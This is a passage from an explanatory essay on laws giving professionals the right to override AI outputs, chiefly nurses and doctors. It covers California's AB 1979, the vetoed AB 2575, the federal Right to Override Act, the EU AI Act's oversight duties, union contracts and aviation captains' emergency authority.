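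The change makes the law more practical, because a hospital can't easily tell whether someone thought about a decision before approving it. It also helped reduce opposition. The California Hospital Association urged the state Assembly to vote no in May (Farouk, 2026, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*), but its *Bill Tracker* lists it as neutral on the amended bill.

The freedom to disagree with AI is of little use to an expert who does not notice its errors. AB 1979's author, Mia Bonta, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 per cent when a systematically biased model advised them. The bill does not require hospitals to test whether staff can catch such errors, or to keep staff in practice.

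The law also does not expressly ban retaliation. Licensing boards and other regulators enforce it, and a board can seek a court order if the use of AI amounts to practising without a licence. A nurse fired for overriding the AI could argue that a hospital that punishes overrides has not taken reasonable steps to preserve her judgement. But the law has not yet taken effect, so no court has ruled on that argument, and even if a regulator agreed with her, she might not get her job back.

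Another new law, SB 947, offers some indirect help from July 2027. Employers will not be able to discipline or dismiss anyone on the basis of software output alone, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. If monitoring software flagged a nurse for overriding too many alerts, her manager would need other evidence to punish her. The law would not stop a manager who had independently decided the overrides were wrong.

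### The protection that California rejected

AB 2575, by Assembly Member Liz Ortega, addressed both punishment and liability. The June text, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" her overriding a system's output or relying on it. It would also have let a worker complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law. The protection for reliance matters because a hospital might also blame a nurse for following a system it told her to use.

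Staff could also have asked for a list of the hospital's clinical AI systems, with each system's intended patients and known limitations, and a summary of how its developer had validated it. A radiologist needs this information to judge whether a tool is reliable for a particular patient.

The liability clause concerned a defence called superseding cause, in which a defendant argues that a later event, such as another person's serious mistake, broke the link between the defendant's own mistake and the harm. For example, if an AI system recommended ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse gave it, the developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the system was the true cause. AB 2575 would have barred this argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, which could include the hospital.

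Defendants could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame. If a jury awarded $1 million and found the developer 60 per cent at fault, for example, the developer would owe $600,000 where damages are divided in proportion to fault. It would have owed nothing if it had won on superseding cause.

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have prevented the defendant from escaping liability by blaming the person who failed to stop it. The bill was vetoed, so defendants can still make that second argument.

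### Who wanted the bill and who opposed it

The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills. Its president, Sandy Reding, called nurses the last line of defence for patients and accused employers of wanting machines to overrule nurses, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. The union also argued that AB 2575 would stop companies from scapegoating the worker who used the tool.

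The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, joined hospitals and health plans in opposing AB 2575, although the bill would have protected doctors too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) quotes their coalition's objections to the April version. The coalition argued that the bill would overwhelm clinicians with disclosures, create "perverse liability incentives" and impair oversight of clinical quality. The last objection is serious, because a hospital needs to be able to act against a doctor who repeatedly overrides good advice.

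The technology industry group TechNet and two allied organisations objected that the bill's definitions could cover note-taking and scheduling software. They also opposed a ban on technology that would "replace or limit" professional judgement, since software that screens X-rays for tumours already replaces part of a radiologist's judgement. Ortega narrowed the definitions and dropped that ban.

She also agreed to add the word "solely" to the retaliation clause and to state that workers still had to meet the ordinary standard of care. This addressed another concern raised by a committee of California's Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, that the original wording might shield employees from professional accountability and leave it all with the employer.

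### The governor's reasons

Holland & Knight report that Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he considered the "solely" standard impractical. He also argued that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. But he supported the bill's aims and encouraged legislators to try again.

Both objections have some merit, but they are reasons to repair the bill. Employers rarely punish someone for only one reason, so a hospital could defeat many complaints by adding that the nurse had been late or rude. It could also answer that it had punished her for poor care and not for the override. The Commissioner would then have to decide whether the care was poor, and could obtain an opinion from an independent nurse or doctor, as courts do in malpractice cases.

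Neither objection applies to the liability clause, which courts would have enforced. Newsom's message did not discuss that clause, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), so his view of it is unknown.

The veto left existing protections in place, so National Nurses United overstated its effect when it said, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses". Section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code already prohibits health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about unsafe care. A nurse who reports a faulty alert may therefore be better protected than one who overrides it without complaining, which is another reason to write down an objection at the time. Despite the veto, unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed for, according to *On AI,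 Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

### The federal Right to Override Act

U.S. Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in October 2025. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The bill is more detailed than either California bill. It covers doctors, nurses and other licensed professionals, including those who decide for insurers whether to pay for a treatment.

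Section 101 would require employers that use clinical AI to adopt a policy that does not let its outputs replace a professional's independent judgement. The policy would also have to let her override an output promptly if she judges at the time that this is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Because the protection depends on her judgement at the time, a later test result would not remove it.

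The same section would require training on how to use the system, when and how to override it, how its developer built it, and where it may be biased or otherwise limited. Like AB 1979, it does not require practice without the system. Each employer would also need a committee that meets at least quarterly, has at least as many non-managers as managers, and includes seats for any union. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but could reject them.

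Section 201 would bar an employer from punishing a professional for an override that followed the policy rules. The definition of punishment is broad and includes a more burdensome schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients. Section 202 would protect people who complain about violations, help an investigation or discuss a possible violation with a colleague.

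Two federal departments would share enforcement. The health department's Office for Civil Rights would handle complaints about policies, training and committees, and could impose civil fines. The Labor Department would handle retaliation and could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. A worker could also sue in federal court for up to three times her losses, or for fixed damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each unlawful punishment and $10,000 to $100,000 for each act of retaliation against a whistleblower. The employer could not use an agreement signed before the dispute to force her into private arbitration.

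The Act would avoid the problem with "solely". For complaints to the Labor Department, it adopts the burden of proof from a law that protects whistleblowers in aviation. The worker has to show only that her override contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the override.

| | AB 2575 (vetoed) | Right to Override Act (not enacted) |
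|---|---|---|
| Protects a worker who overrides | Yes | Yes |
| Protects a worker who follows a wrong output | Yes | No |
| What part the override must have played in the punishment | The only reason | A contributing reason, in complaints to the Labor Department |
| Where she can take her case | Labor Commissioner | Labor Department or federal court |
| Limits the developer's defences | Yes | No |

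Under section 303, a patient could still sue a professional for malpractice over an override. The Act would not determine who pays for harm when nobody overrides the AI. A nurse who doubted an alert would keep her job if she overrode it, but she might be sued whether she overrode it or followed it.

### Override records and learning from mistakes

The Act's limit on sharing override data is its hardest part to reconcile with good practice. The employer's policy must prohibit sharing this data about a particular professional, or about a group if someone could reasonably infer who its members are. The Act's definition of override data covers following outputs as well as rejecting them.

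The limit is sensible because a manager who could rank nurses by override rate might pressure those who override most, and they would soon start following the AI's advice. But someone has to check whether overrides were right, and this can require data on individuals. The bail study could identify the few judges who improved on the algorithm only because it had data on each judge.

The Act does not define "sharing". If it means giving records to outsiders or to a nurse's manager, a hospital's quality reviewers could still examine individual cases. If it also means giving them to anyone else at the hospital, the reviewers could not, because the Act has no exception for confidential review by colleagues. Its exceptions do allow a hospital to explain a decision to a patient, and the data to be shared in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or any other violation of law. Under the broader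 reading, a nurse's written reason for an override could be used against her in court, but it could not be shared with her colleagues to help them learn from it.

Within these limits, hospitals could still pool overrides by type of case, because the Act expressly allows them to review how well the AI performs. On a small ward with three night nurses, even pooled figures might identify someone, so the hospital would have to combine figures from several wards.

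Losing each expert's individual figures matters little for rare decisions. A nurse who was right in ten of 20 alert overrides could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. The loss is greater for a radiologist who disagrees with her software hundreds of times a year, because her own results could show which kinds of scan she misjudges. Congress could solve this by allowing a reviewer to assess cases without names and give each expert her own results in confidence.

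### The power to override under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the system's design and the choice of the person who oversees it. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit, policing and medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the circumstances, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it.

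Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If an organisation has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the developer and the authorities. Together, the two articles cover refusals of anything from a single output to the whole system, although only the organisation has a duty to suspend use.

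The word "authority" may give experts some protection. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission for every override, or who expects discipline if she is wrong, arguably lacks the authority Article 26 requires. But neither article expressly prohibits retaliation, so she would have to rely on national employment law.

"Competence" is similarly open-ended. Neither article requires overseers to maintain their skills, do a minimum amount of unaided work or take a test without the system. A regulator could reasonably argue that an overseer whose skill has faded is no longer competent, but a hospital could cite her 20-year-old qualification and a recent software course as evidence that she is. Reactor operators and airline pilots, by contrast, must meet fixed minimums of recent practice.

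The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European experts' freedom to refuse AI depends mainly on national law, professional rules and their contracts.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. A doctor's failure to override a faulty system would be such an omission. An injured patient in the EU who can show that the software was defective will therefore have much of the protection that AB 2575's liability clause would have given patients in California. The manufacturer may still be able to recover part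 of the money from the doctor or her hospital under national law.

### What a union contract can add

Healthcare Brew has reported that nurses' unions have begun to negotiate rules on AI, and a contract can fill some gaps in the law. Most American union contracts already require just cause for discipline. If a nurse disputes her punishment, the union can file a grievance and, if that fails, take the case to an arbitrator. Arbitrators commonly ask whether the employee knew the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly and whether the penalty fits the offence. These questions would help a nurse whose hospital never made clear whether she could override an alert.

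A clause on AI could go further by requiring notice before a hospital introduces a system, giving nurses a say in choosing it, and ruling out discipline for a good-faith override. It could also require the hospital to pay for regular practice without the system, which none of the laws above requires. An arbitrator may know no more about medicine than California's Labor Commissioner, but the two sides choose the arbitrator together and can agree in advance to consult an independent clinician.

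The Right to Override Act would leave such contracts in force, so a union could negotiate more than the federal minimum. But a contract protects only the staff it covers, and usually has to be renegotiated every few years. It binds only the hospital and the union, so it cannot stop a patient from suing a nurse, a licensing board from investigating her, or a developer from blaming her in court.

### California's limit on lawyers

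A new California law also prohibits lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs or providing legal judgement, entirely to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The governor's office describes the law as a way to keep lawyers responsible for practising law.

As described, the rule imposes a duty on lawyers, whereas AB 1979 lets clinicians use their discretion. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief without reading it would presumably break the rule. But the rule gives a junior lawyer no clear right to refuse if her firm tells her to use an AI research tool that she thinks misses important court decisions. She could point out that she is responsible for the result, but the firm might still give her next case to someone more willing to use the tool.

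The word "fully" also means that lawyers can still delegate much of a task. A lawyer who has an AI system draft every brief and then corrects each one would probably comply, because she has not handed over the whole task. Yet after ten years she may no longer be able to write a brief herself or notice a missing argument. The rule could slow deskilling if it leads lawyers to do more of the reasoning themselves, but it sets no minimum for how much they must do.

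### The captain's emergency authority

Aviation law gives the pilot in command much clearer power. Under section 91.3 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations, she is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, she may break any rule in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires, though the FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. Under section 121.557, captains on scheduled airline flights have similar emergency powers and must report any deviation within ten days of returning to their home base.

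As in the refusal procedure described earlier, the captain can act without permission while the aircraft is in danger but must explain her decision afterwards. Unlike a nurse who must wait for a doctor's approval, she has both responsibility for the flight and the authority to change it.

Even a captain is not always allowed to override automation. European rules require pilots to immediately follow an anti-collision system's instruction to climb or descend, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The systems on two approaching aircraft coordinate their instructions, so a pilot who did the opposite could cause a collision. Hospitals could apply the same reasoning to the few systems where one person's refusal would make it dangerous for another to comply.

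The captain's authority is a limited model for other professions. It belongs to one person on each flight, so a first officer who distrusts the automation has to persuade the captain. The captain may break rules only in an emergency, and the two sections do not prohibit an airline from disciplining a pilot who ignores its autopilot policy on a routine flight. Emergencies are also rare and usually obvious, whereas a nurse may doubt several alerts in one shift without knowing whether any matter.
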